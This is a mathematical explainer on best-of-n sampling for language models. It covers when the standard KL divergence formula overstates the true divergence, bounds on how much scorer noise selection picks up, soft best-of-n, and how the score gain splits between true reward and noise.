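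With exact distillation, the first round of best-of-2 adds 0.19 nats of divergence, and the amount each later round adds approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence should therefore grow almost linearly with the number of rounds. Sessa and colleagues saw a linear increase when they applied a version of the method to Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model. Their version approximates best-of-2 and updates its starting policy continuously instead of in separate rounds, so the match with the n² rule is only rough.

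## Where the KL formula is only an upper bound

The derivation of K_n assumes that each output occupies a single point on the quantile scale. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has only finitely many outputs, so each one has a positive probability and covers an interval of that scale. For such models, Beirami et al. proved that K_n is an upper bound on the KL divergence and that the true value can be far lower. Earlier work had generally treated the formula as an equality. Mroueh lists several papers that did so, including those by Stiennon et al., Nakano et al. and Gao et al.

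### The exact probabilities

Assume for now that no two possible outputs have the same score. For a given output y, let b be the probability that a random base-policy output scores no higher than y, and let a be the probability that it scores strictly lower.

1. The base policy produces y with probability b − a.

2. As in the derivation of K_n, the winner scores no higher than y with probability bⁿ. It scores strictly lower with probability aⁿ.

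3. Best-of-n therefore returns y with probability bⁿ − aⁿ.

4. The KL divergence is the sum, over all outputs, of

   (bⁿ − aⁿ) log( (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a) ).

One of Beirami and colleagues' examples is a model with three outputs. Best-of-10 changes their probabilities as follows.

| Output | Base probability | Quantiles a to b | Best-of-10 probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 |
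| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.58 |
| Best | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.651 | 6.51 |

The KL divergence is 1.03 nats, 0.37 less than K_10, which is 1.40. The best output illustrates how this gap arises. With continuous scores, the factor 10u⁹ would rise from 3.87 to 10 between quantiles 0.9 and 1. Here a single output covers that whole range, so its factor is the average over the range, 6.51.

By the chain rule, K_n equals the true divergence plus the total loss from this averaging within each stretch. The loss in each stretch is a KL divergence weighted by the output's chance of winning, so it cannot be negative, and K_n is never below the true divergence. The best output accounts for only 0.02 nats of the loss. The middle output accounts for 0.35 nats because its stretch is wide and the factor would have varied from 0.0002 to 3.87 across it.

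Sessa and colleagues write the same best-of-n probability as the base probability times b^(n−1) times a correction for repeated outputs. The correction lies between 1 and n. For a rare output far from the bottom of the ranking, a and b are nearly equal and the correction is close to n, so the base probability is multiplied by approximately n·u^(n−1), as in the continuous case.

### Two equally likely outputs

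The simplest counterexample in Beirami and colleagues' paper is a model that produces one of two outputs with equal odds. The scorer prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first output only if all n samples are the first, which has probability 2^(−n), so the KL divergence is

log 2 − h(2^(−n)),

where h(x) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities x and 1 − x.

| Samples n | True KL (nats) | K_n (nats) |
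|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 3.62 |

The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats. By n = 10 the policy returns the better output 99.9% of the time and further samples barely change it, but K_n grows without limit.

### When the formula is accurate

If no output has a probability above δ, the gap between K_n and the true divergence is at most

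2n(n−1)δ.

Beirami and colleagues prove this by showing that an output with base probability π contributes at most 2n(n−1)π² to the gap. The sum of π² over all outputs is the chance that two independent samples are identical. A batch of n samples contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the gap is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs in the batch. The formula is therefore nearly exact when repeats are very unlikely.

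For n = 100 and δ = one in a million, the gap is at most 0.02 nats. For δ = one in a thousand, the bound is 19.8 nats, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed K_100 itself.

The theorem's bound on the gap is very loose in some cases. If the model has L equally likely outputs and n is much smaller than L, the gap is about (n/L)²/24. The table compares the actual gap with the bound at n = 100, where K_n is 3.615.

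| Equally likely outputs L | True KL (nats) | Actual gap | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.302 | 1.313 | 1,980 |
| 100 | 3.574 | 0.041 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 3.615 | 0.0004 | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.615 | 0.000004 | 1.98 |

With 100 equally likely outputs, a batch of 100 almost always contains repeats, yet the formula is off by only about 1%. In Beirami and colleagues' plots for uniform models, the divergence also levels off only once n is around L, the number of possible outputs. A small n²δ is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the formula to be accurate.

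For language models, the gap depends heavily on the length of the answer. Suppose the model gives each token of its most likely answer a probability of 0.9. If that answer is 5 tokens long, its probability is 0.59, and a batch of 100 contains about 59 copies of it. If it is 200 tokens long, its probability is about 7 in 10 billion, and the gap at n = 100 is at most 0.00001 nats.

### When the gap grows without limit

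Let p be the base probability of the highest-scoring output. Best-of-n multiplies this probability by (1 − (1−p)ⁿ)/p, which is less than 1/p, and multiplies no other output's probability by a larger factor. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it cannot exceed log(1/p), whereas K_n is roughly log n − 1. When np is large, the gap is therefore about log(np) − 1. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the gap grows at least as fast as log(np), up to smaller terms. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the true divergence is at most 4.61 nats and K_n is 5.91.

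A small np doesn't guarantee that the formula is accurate, because other outputs can repeat too. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, the best of five outputs has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally.

| Samples n | np for the best output | True KL (nats) | K_n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.67 | 8.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 9.21 | 12.82 |

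At n = 100, the batch probably doesn't contain the best output, so best-of-n nearly always returns the second best. The divergence stays near log 4, or 1.39 nats, until batches are large enough to include the rare best output. It then climbs again and levels off at log 10,000. K_n rises smoothly, without this plateau near log 4.

Beirami and colleagues also tested four prompts on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. In one test, they scored each answer by its log-probability under the model, so selection favoured the answers most likely to be drawn more than once. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", K_n was well above their other estimates by around n = 20. The result was similar when they rewarded short answers. They picked the prompts by hand to show different behaviours, so we can't infer from the experiment how often the formula fails in ordinary use.

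### Estimating the true divergence

Computing the exact divergence requires the rank and probability of every possible output. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the base probability of the winner, which a developer can get by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If this probability is ε, the estimate is

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ [ log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) log( (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ)/ε ).

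The estimator treats the winner as the best of all possible outputs. It applies a single factor to the winner, which occupies the top stretch of width ε, and the continuous calculation to everything below. The developer runs best-of-n several times and averages the estimates. For the two-output model at n = 10, the estimator gives 0.687 nats, and the true value is 0.685.

Each estimate lies between 0 and K_n. Beirami and colleagues prove that d_n(ε) is an upper bound on the true divergence if the winner is the best possible output. In practice the winner is often some other output, and they conjecture that the estimator's expected value is an upper bound in that case too. They support the conjecture with tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests but do not prove it.

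No proof seems to have appeared in print since then. One does follow from the way K_n splits into the true divergence and the losses within stretches:

1. When an output with stretch a to b wins, the averaging removes D(a/b) nats. Here D(x) is the KL divergence between a density proportional to u^(n−1) and a uniform density, both on the interval from x to 1. Only the ratio a/b matters, because rescaling an interval doesn't change the divergence.

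2. D(x) falls as x rises. If we stretch all the intervals to the same length, the density with the smaller x leans more heavily towards the top end. Leaning an increasing density further towards the top raises its divergence from the uniform one.

3. Since ε = b − a and b is at most 1, the ratio a/b equals 1 − ε/b, which is at most 1 − ε. Hence D(a/b) is at least D(1−ε).

4. For the same winner, the estimator subtracts (1 − (1−ε)ⁿ) D(1−ε) from K_n. This is at most D(1−ε), and so at most D(a/b). The estimator never subtracts more than the true loss, and its average over winners is therefore at least the true divergence.

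Like the analysis by Beirami and colleagues, the argument requires finitely many outputs with distinct scores. It does not cover the spread of the estimates, which can be wide when a rare output appears in some batches but not others.

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text without probabilities. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) work without these probabilities in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. Best-of-n changes an output's probability by a factor of (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), where a is the share of samples that score below that output and b is the share that score below or level with it. A developer can estimate both shares by drawing more samples and comparing scores. Schweisthal and colleagues use the factor to estimate the true reward of best-of-n from logged data, but it also gives the KL divergence, which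 is the average of the factor's logarithm among winners.

In soft best-of-n, a higher score makes an output more likely to be selected but doesn't guarantee it. For this method, *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves a guarantee for a different estimator, log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities in a batch. The estimator's expected value is at least the KL divergence of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the divergence that soft best-of-n approaches in very large batches by less than log 2. The result doesn't help with ordinary best-of-n when scores are distinct, because the selection then has zero entropy and the estimate is log n.

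### Tied and pass/fail scores

Different outputs can also get the same score, for example when a test suite returns only pass or fail, or when a language-model judge gives marks from 1 to 10. Random tie-breaking keeps tied outputs in the same proportions as under the base policy, so the KL divergence is the same as if they were a single output.

In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive the factor for tied outputs by counting. If j other samples tie with a given sample for the top score, that sample is selected with probability 1/(j+1). Summing over j gives (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a) again, where b − a is now the total probability of all outputs with that score.

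For a pass/fail scorer, let p be the probability that a random base-policy output passes.

1. The winner fails only if every sample fails, which has probability (1−p)ⁿ.

2. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of each passing output by (1 − (1−p)ⁿ)/p, and that of each failing output by (1−p)^(n−1).

3. Averaging the logarithms of these factors among winners gives the exact KL divergence:

   (1 − (1−p)ⁿ) log( (1 − (1−p)ⁿ)/p ) + (1−p)ⁿ (n−1) log(1−p).

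As n grows, (1−p)ⁿ goes to zero and the divergence levels off at log(1/p). For p = 0.1 the values are as follows.

| Samples n | Chance that the winner passes | True KL (nats) | K_n (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 96% | 2.03 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 2.30 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 2.30 | 5.91 |

Once a batch contains a passing output, more samples can't improve on it. The winner is then a random draw from the passing outputs, just as if the developer had sampled until the first pass. This happens even when every output is a long and unique text, so a tiny δ doesn't rule out errors from ties. The divergence has a similar cap when scores have more levels. If a judge gives its top mark to a fifth of all outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats.

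The divergence depends on the tie-breaking rule. Taking the first passing sample is equivalent to choosing one at random, because the order of independent samples carries no information. But if the rule picks the shortest passing sample, length acts as a second score. The policy then keeps moving towards short outputs as n grows, and its divergence can rise well above log(1/p), though not above K_n.

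A cap on how far selection can shift the output distribution also limits how much a larger batch can exploit a scorer's mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies pass/fail verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. It then accepts 22% of all answers, and 82% of those are correct. The chance of returning an accepted, correct answer is 75% with 10 samples, and it levels off at 82% rather than falling as more samples are drawn.

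### The condition in OpenAI's post

OpenAI's 2022 post gives the formula as exact when the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. No language model with finitely many outputs meets this condition. Beirami and colleagues write that the post's derivation leaves an assumption implicit, namely that n²δ is small, which makes the formula a good approximation for such a model. The post doesn't specify how rare a model's outputs must be for the formula to come close.

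The condition is also slightly too weak. An image generator with continuous outputs may have no point masses, but if the scorer is pass/fail, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p). For the formula to be exact, the scores must have no point masses either, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar require when they derive the continuous factor.

### As a ceiling and as an axis

A developer who wants to guarantee that best-of-n stays close to the base policy can safely use K_n, because the true KL divergence is never larger. The bound also holds for an average over prompts. It extends to a variant that builds an answer in blocks, drawing n candidates for each block and keeping the best. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then at most K_n times the expected number of blocks. With 4 candidates per block and 10 blocks, this gives 6.4 nats. Identical candidates are more common with short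 blocks than with whole answers, so the bound is probably looser here.

Researchers also plot reward against K_n to show how reward changes as a policy moves away from the base policy. For short or repetitive answers, this puts the best-of-n points too far to the right. With the pass/fail scorer above, going from 100 to 1,000 samples moves the point 2.29 nats to the right, although the policy has almost stopped changing. On the plot, this looks like further optimisation that brought no benefit.

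A mix of prompts can hide the formula's overestimate. Suppose half the prompts have long, varied answers, and for the other half the highest-scoring answer has probability 0.59 under the base model. At n = 100, the divergence is about 3.62 nats on the first half and at most 0.53 on the second. The average is at most 2.07 nats, but a plot that uses the formula for its KL axis shows 3.62.

The error also affects comparisons with reinforcement learning. Researchers usually estimate reinforcement learning's KL divergence from the probabilities of sampled outputs, so if they use K_n for best-of-n, they may overstate the divergence of best-of-n alone. Beirami and colleagues conclude that published trade-off curves based on the formula are conservative, since best-of-n reaches the same reward at a divergence no greater than the plots show. For long answers with finely graded scores, the correction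 is negligible unless the scorer adds fresh noise each time it scores an answer. If the scores consist only of such noise, the true divergence is zero for every n.

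## The expected maximum of Gaussian noise compared with the information bound

The choice in best-of-100 carries at most 4.61 nats of information about the scorer's errors. If those errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this limit means that the winner's error averages at most 3.03σ. The KL divergence formula gives a tighter ceiling of 2.69σ. When all outputs are equally good, the actual average is 2.51σ.

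The winner's average error is largest when all outputs are equally good, because the output with the largest error in the batch then always wins. If the true rewards differ, an output with a smaller error sometimes wins, which lowers the average.

### The exact value

Let φ be the density of a standard normal variable and Φ(x) the probability that the variable is below x. The largest of n such variables is below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, so its density is nφ(x)Φ(x)^(n−1) and its average is

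a_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx.

Multiplying every error by σ multiplies the largest by σ, so the selected noise is σ·a_n.

For n = 2, the integral gives a₂ = 1/√π ≈ 0.564. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. For two independent standard normal errors, the average has mean zero and the distance has mean 2/√π, which gives the result. For n = 3, the value is 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.846, which is the 0.85 in Smith and Winkler's example with three worthless options.

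As *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* notes, a closed form exists only up to n = 5, and larger batches generally require numerical integration. The post gives a few lines of Python for the expected distance between the largest and smallest of n normal samples, which is 2a_n by symmetry. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists a_n to ten decimal places for every n up to 200. For a quick estimate, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, fitted the formula

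a_n ≈ (0.2069 log log n + 0.942)⁴

for n from 2 to 100 million. It gives 2.50 at n = 100, where the exact value is 2.508.

The expected maximum of the noise grows slowly with n. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds 0.97σ, from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73σ, and from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61σ. Gui and colleagues estimate that, when σ = 1, raising a top score of a by one unit requires multiplying n by roughly e^a, which is about 20 at a = 3. The exact values give a factor of about 40, from roughly 440 samples to 18,000, because the required rate of increase in n itself grows as the score rises from 3 to 4.

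Selecting the maximum also disfavors accurately scored outputs. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, and only one bidder knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate the value, which happens once in 512 auctions. Similarly, if a scorer makes no error on one of ten equally good outputs and symmetric, independent errors on the rest, the accurately scored output is almost never selected.

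### The ceiling σ√(2 log n)

The usual upper bound on a_n comes from the moment-generating function, the average of exp(te) as a function of t. Let M be the largest of the n errors and t any positive number.

1. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

   exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)].

2. exp(tM) is one of the n positive numbers exp(te₁), …, exp(teₙ), so it is at most their sum. Each has an average of at most exp(t²σ²/2), which is the definition of sub-Gaussian. Therefore

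   E[exp(tM)] ≤ n exp(t²σ²/2).

3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

   E[M] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2.

4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where both terms equal half of σ√(2 log n). Hence

   E[M] ≤ σ√(2 log n).

The bound holds for every sub-Gaussian error because the proof doesn't use the exact shape of the normal distribution. Nobel (2023) points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the proof doesn't use independence either.

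The ceiling applies to the average over batches, so a single batch can exceed it. With 100 independent normal errors, the largest exceeds the ceiling of 3.03σ in about 11% of batches. With 10,000 errors, the largest exceeds the ceiling of 4.29σ in about 8%. This chance goes to zero as n grows, which Nobel lists as a corollary of the limit theorem for normal maxima.

### How slowly the average approaches the ceiling

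For independent normal errors, the ratio of a_n to √(2 log n) tends slowly to 1, and a_n is below √(2 log n) for every finite n. The ratio is 0.83 at n = 100 and 0.90 at n = 10,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a_n as 6.447 for ten billion samples, a ratio of 0.95. Reaching 0.99 would take roughly 10⁷⁰ samples.

A rough derivation of a_n starts with the level x that one error in n exceeds, because the largest of n errors should lie near x.

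1. For large x, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x is close to φ(x)/x. Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

   x²/2 + log x + ½ log 2π = log n.

2. Dropping the two smaller terms on the left gives x = √(2 log n).

3. Keeping them, with √(2 log n) as an estimate of x inside the logarithm, lowers x by about

   (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)).

This correction shrinks slowly, from 0.67 at n = 100 to 0.43 at n = 1 billion, because its denominator grows only like the square root of log n and its numerator grows too.

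The average of the maximum lies slightly above the level x, because the distribution of the maximum has a longer tail on the right. Once shifted by x and multiplied by √(2 log n), this distribution approaches a fixed shape called the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is Euler's constant γ ≈ 0.577. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) uses this limit to derive the expansion of the mean:

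a_n ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)) + γ/√(2 log n).

At n = 100 the three terms are 3.03, −0.67 and 0.19, which add up to 2.56. The exact value is 2.51. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) gives a further correction to x, which lowers the estimate to 2.52.

DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge statisticians to stop using √(2 log n) to approximate a_n unless n is "fantastically large". They suggest instead using the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability e^(−γ)/n, or about 0.56/n. For n = 10,000, this gives 3.86 and √(2 log n) gives 4.29, while the exact value is 3.85.

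The difference matters when someone uses √(2 log n) to decide whether a high score could be due to noise. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 noisy measurements, of which 60 contained a real signal of about 3σ. With a threshold of √(2 log n), they detected 6.2 of the 60 signals on average. Lowering the threshold to about 3.81, close to the median of the largest noise value, raised the average to 13.6 but also produced somewhat more false discoveries.

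√(2 log n) is good enough for questions about growth alone. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual outputs before choosing the best. They prove that, in a simplified linear model, this raises the chosen output's true reward by at least a constant times √(log n). A correction that shrinks as n grows doesn't affect this result.

### Two bounds from one inequality

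The ceiling σ√(2 log n) is also a special case of a general bound on how far any change of distribution can raise an average. The general bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, also known as the entropy inequality. Let Q be the old distribution, P the new one and f any function for which the averages below are finite. Then

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)],

where the subscripts show which distribution the average is over.

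To prove it, let Q_f be the distribution obtained by reweighting Q in proportion to exp(f). Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P‖Q_f) = KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + log E_Q[exp(f)].

The left-hand side is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. Equality holds only when P is Q_f, meaning the new distribution is an exponential tilt of the old one.

**The bound from KL divergence.** Let Q be the distribution of a random output's error and P the distribution of the winner's error.

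1. Apply the inequality to f = te. For sub-Gaussian errors, log E_Q[exp(te)] is at most t²σ²/2, so

   E_P[e] ≤ KL(P‖Q)/t + tσ²/2.

2. Choosing t = √(2 KL(P‖Q))/σ gives

   E_P[e] ≤ σ√(2 KL(P‖Q)).

3. When best-of-n draws its samples independently from the same distribution, the KL divergence is at most K_n. The selected noise is therefore at most σ√(2K_n).

Mroueh proves this bound for the score itself, where σ measures the spread of scores under the base policy, and presents it as a refinement of σ√(2 log n). The same argument applies to any function of the sample, including the error.

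With fresh noise, this bound must use the KL divergence of the errors rather than the outputs. If all outputs are equally good and the scorer has only fresh noise, the KL divergence of the outputs is zero, but the winner's error still averages σ·a_n. We can apply the bound by treating each output and its error as one sample. The winning pair then has a KL divergence of at most K_n from an ordinary pair, and the same limit holds for the errors alone.

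**The bound from mutual information.** Russo and Zou apply the same inequality to each output separately.

1. Let D_i be the KL divergence between the distribution of output i's error when it wins and the ordinary distribution of that error. By the argument above, the average error of output i when it wins is at most σ√(2D_i).

2. Let p_i be the probability that output i wins. The square root is concave, so averaging over the winners gives a selected noise of at most

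   σ√(2 Σ p_i D_i).

3. The mutual information I between the winner's index and the errors is the same kind of average, except that it measures the change in the whole list of errors and not just in the winner's own. Looking at only one entry of the list cannot increase the divergence, so Σ p_i D_i ≤ I and the selected noise is at most

   σ√(2I).

Since I is at most log n, this gives σ√(2 log n) again.

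For independent normal errors and equally good outputs, D_i equals K_n and I equals log n. The difference, (n−1)/n nats, is information about the losing outputs' errors and adds nothing about the size of the winner's error. Stopping at step 2 therefore gives the tighter bound σ√(2K_n).

For other selection rules, the last step can loosen the bound much more. In Russo and Zou's example, where one candidate's error decides which of 16 others wins, the choice carries 2.77 nats of information and the bound from mutual information is 2.35σ. But the choice doesn't change the distribution of the winner's own error, so step 2 correctly gives zero.

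The mutual information bound holds for any selection rule and any dependence between the errors, while K_n requires independent samples. If two normal errors are always exact opposites, the larger one averages 0.80σ, which is above σ√(2K₂) = 0.62σ but below σ√(2 log 2) = 1.18σ.

Russo and Zou also allow each error to have its own σ_i. The bound then uses the square root of the average σ_i² among selected outputs. If the scorer is much noisier on some outputs, those outputs tend to be selected more often, so this value can be larger than the σ_i of a typical output.

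When an output is selected at random from the top k of n equally good outputs, the mutual information bound on its expected noise is σ√(2 log(n/k)). For the top 10 of 100, the bound is 2.15σ and the expected noise is about 1.73σ. Best-of-10 has the same bound, but its expected noise is 1.54σ.

### How close the bounds are

The table gives the exact value and both bounds in units of σ for independent normal errors and equally good outputs. The percentages show how far each bound exceeds the exact value.

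| Samples n | Exact value a_n | KL bound √(2K_n) | Excess | Information bound √(2 log n) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 10% | 1.18 | 109% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 9% | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 7% | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 6% | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 5% | 4.29 | 11% |

If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, best-of-100 picks a response whose score is 1.25 points too high on average. The KL bound on this error is 1.34 points, and the information bound is 1.52 points.

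At n = 100, the information bound is 0.53σ higher than the expected maximum of the noise. Leaving out the information about the losing outputs removes 0.35σ of this excess. The other 0.18σ comes from the shape of the winner's error distribution.

For very small batches, a bound that uses only the variance can do better than either of these. If the errors are independent and identically distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is at most

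σ(n−1)/√(2n−1).

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) traces the variance bound to two papers from 1954. No smaller bound is possible from the variance alone. At n = 2 it gives 0.58σ, only 2.3% above the value for normal errors. The KL bound is tighter from n = 4, and the information bound is tighter from n = 12. The variance bound grows roughly like √(n/2), reaching 7.02σ at n = 100. The KL bound is only 2.69σ there because its sub-Gaussian assumption rules out rare, very large errors.

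### Why tilting does better than best-of-n

The KL bound is an equality when the new distribution is an exponential tilt of a normal distribution. Tilting at temperature λ multiplies the density of the errors by exp(e/λ), up to rescaling. For a normal density the exponent becomes

−e²/(2σ²) + e/λ = −(e − σ²/λ)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

The result is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of m = σ²/λ. Its KL divergence from the original is m²/(2σ²), so m = σ√(2 KL), which equals the bound.

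Best-of-n changes the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. It never coincides with tilting when the scores are normally distributed and n is 2 or more, by the result of Balasundaram and Rameshwar, so the KL bound is not exact for normal errors. The next table compares best-of-100 with the tilted distribution that has the same KL divergence.

| Distribution of the winner's error | Best-of-100 | Tilted normal |
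|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original | 3.62 nats | 3.62 nats |
| Mean | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
| Standard deviation | 0.43σ | σ |
| Chance of a negative error | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.36% |
| Chance of an error above 4σ | 0.3% | 9.5% |

The winner of best-of-100 has a negative error only if all 100 errors are negative, so best-of-100 practically rules out the lower half of the distribution. This adds to the KL divergence but does little to raise the mean. Shifting a normal distribution by 2.51σ gives a divergence of 3.14 nats, but best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.62 nats. Almost all of the extra divergence comes from narrowing the distribution, and a small part from making it asymmetric. The distribution keeps narrowing as n grows, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.30σ at n = 10,000, by the approximation in Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper.

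*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an exact expression for how far any other distribution falls short of the tilt when the objective is the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the base policy. The shortfall is λ times that distribution's KL divergence from the tilt. If the two distributions have the same KL divergence from the base policy, their penalties are equal and the whole shortfall is in the expected score. For σ = 1, the tilt in the table has λ = 0.37, and the KL divergence of best-of-100 from it is 0.49 nats. The product is 0.18, which is how far best-of-100 falls below the bound.

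This shortfall rises from 0.06σ at n = 2 to a peak of about 0.20σ when n is in the tens of thousands, then slowly falls towards zero. If the errors are independent and normal, σ√(2K_n) is therefore a fair estimate of the selected noise as well as an upper bound.

### Approximating the tilt with soft best-of-n

Picking from a fixed number of samples can't reproduce the tilted distribution exactly. Any rule that picks one of 100 samples, including best-of-100, multiplies the probability of an output by at most 100. The tilted normal in the table multiplies the density at an error of 4σ by about 1,260, and by even more at larger errors.

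Soft best-of-n comes close to the tilt if the temperature isn't too low for the batch size. As described earlier, it picks each output with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, at a fixed temperature, the KL divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + C²/n),

where C is the standard deviation of exp(score/λ) under the base policy divided by its mean. If the scores are pure normal noise, C² = exp(σ²/λ²) − 1.

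With n = 100 and λ = σ, the bound is 0.017 nats. Soft best-of-n then selects about 0.97σ of noise, close to the σ that the tilt gives, and its KL divergence from the original distribution of errors is about 0.48 nats. Best-of-4 selects slightly more noise, 1.03σ, and has a higher KL divergence, 0.64 nats, but it uses only 4 samples instead of 100.

The number of samples needed grows quickly as the tilt gets stronger. To match the KL divergence of best-of-100, λ has to be 0.37σ, and C² is then about 1,380. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 nats would take about 137,000 samples. A smaller batch may be enough in practice, since the bound is an upper limit.

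*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also gives a rule for scores between 0 and 1. A temperature of at least 1/log(1 + 4nε) is enough to stay within ε nats of the tilt. With 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 nats, this threshold is 0.62, so the best possible output gets at most five times the weight of the worst. In the paper's example with three possible outputs, ordinary best-of-n stays clearly below the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n is around 50. Soft best-of-n follows that trade-off closely because the developer can adjust the temperature as well as n.

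Khalaf and colleagues instead draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and return the output with the highest score. In their numerical tests, this method, called Best-of-Poisson, almost matches the tilt's trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The scores in those tests are quantiles between 0 and 1, so the tests don't show that the method comes as close to the tilt when errors are normally distributed.

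## How selection divides between true reward and noise

If all outputs are equally good, everything that best-of-n adds to the score is error. When outputs differ in quality, part of the increase is true reward. If the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the increase divides between them in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of the increase is true reward, whatever the value of n.

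### Deriving the split

Let the true reward r and the error e be independent normal variables with standard deviations τ and σ, respectively. We measure both relative to their averages under the base policy, so both have mean zero.

1. The score s = r + e is normal with variance τ² + σ². The winner has the highest of n such scores, so its score averages a_n√(τ² + σ²).

2. Let w = τ²/(τ² + σ²) be the share of the score's variance that comes from true reward. The covariance of r and s is τ², and the covariance of ws and s is also τ². The difference r − ws is therefore uncorrelated with s. For jointly normal variables this implies independence, so

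   E[r | s] = ws.

3. Best-of-n chooses by the scores alone, so the same formula holds for the winner. Its expected true gain is

   τ²·a_n/√(τ² + σ²),

   and the rest of its score is the selected noise,

   σ²·a_n/√(τ² + σ²).

The table shows the split for best-of-100 when τ = 1.

| Error σ | Share w | Gain in score | True gain | Selected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
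| 0.5 | 80% | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 20% | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The noisiest scorer reports the largest gain and delivers the smallest.

These are averages, but the pattern rarely reverses in individual batches. When τ = σ, the winner's true reward falls below the base policy's average with probability exactly 1/(n + 1), and its error is negative with the same probability. With n = 100, the winner is therefore almost always better than the base policy's average and scored above its true reward.

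The derivation holds whether the errors are fresh or fixed. Yu and colleagues get the same formula for a fixed error, in a model where outputs are normally distributed feature vectors and the reward model gives weight to features unrelated to quality. Hu and Tang get it for a score measured on a random set of test items. They note that it is the breeder's equation from genetics, in which the improvement in the next generation equals the selected parents' advantage multiplied by the heritable share of the variance.

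### Regressional Goodhart

Gao and colleagues state the second step of the derivation as an identity for variables with any means:

E[r | s = c] = E[r] + (c − E[r] − E[e])·τ²/(τ² + σ²).

They use it to describe regressional Goodhart, the mildest of four versions of Goodhart's law in a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In this version the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. The identity is exact when both are normal. It holds approximately when the true reward is normal and the noise has some other continuous distribution within a narrow range. The discrepancy shrinks faster than σ² as that range narrows.

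Because w doesn't depend on n and a_n always rises with n, true reward never falls as n grows in this model. For τ = σ = 1, the true gain is 1.09 at n = 10, 1.77 at n = 100, 2.29 at n = 1,000 and 2.72 at n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues infer that the declines in true reward they measured must come from errors with other distributions or from another version of Goodhart's law. Arbuzov likewise notes that when the maximum is taken under normal noise, true reward grows like √(log n) and cannot fall.

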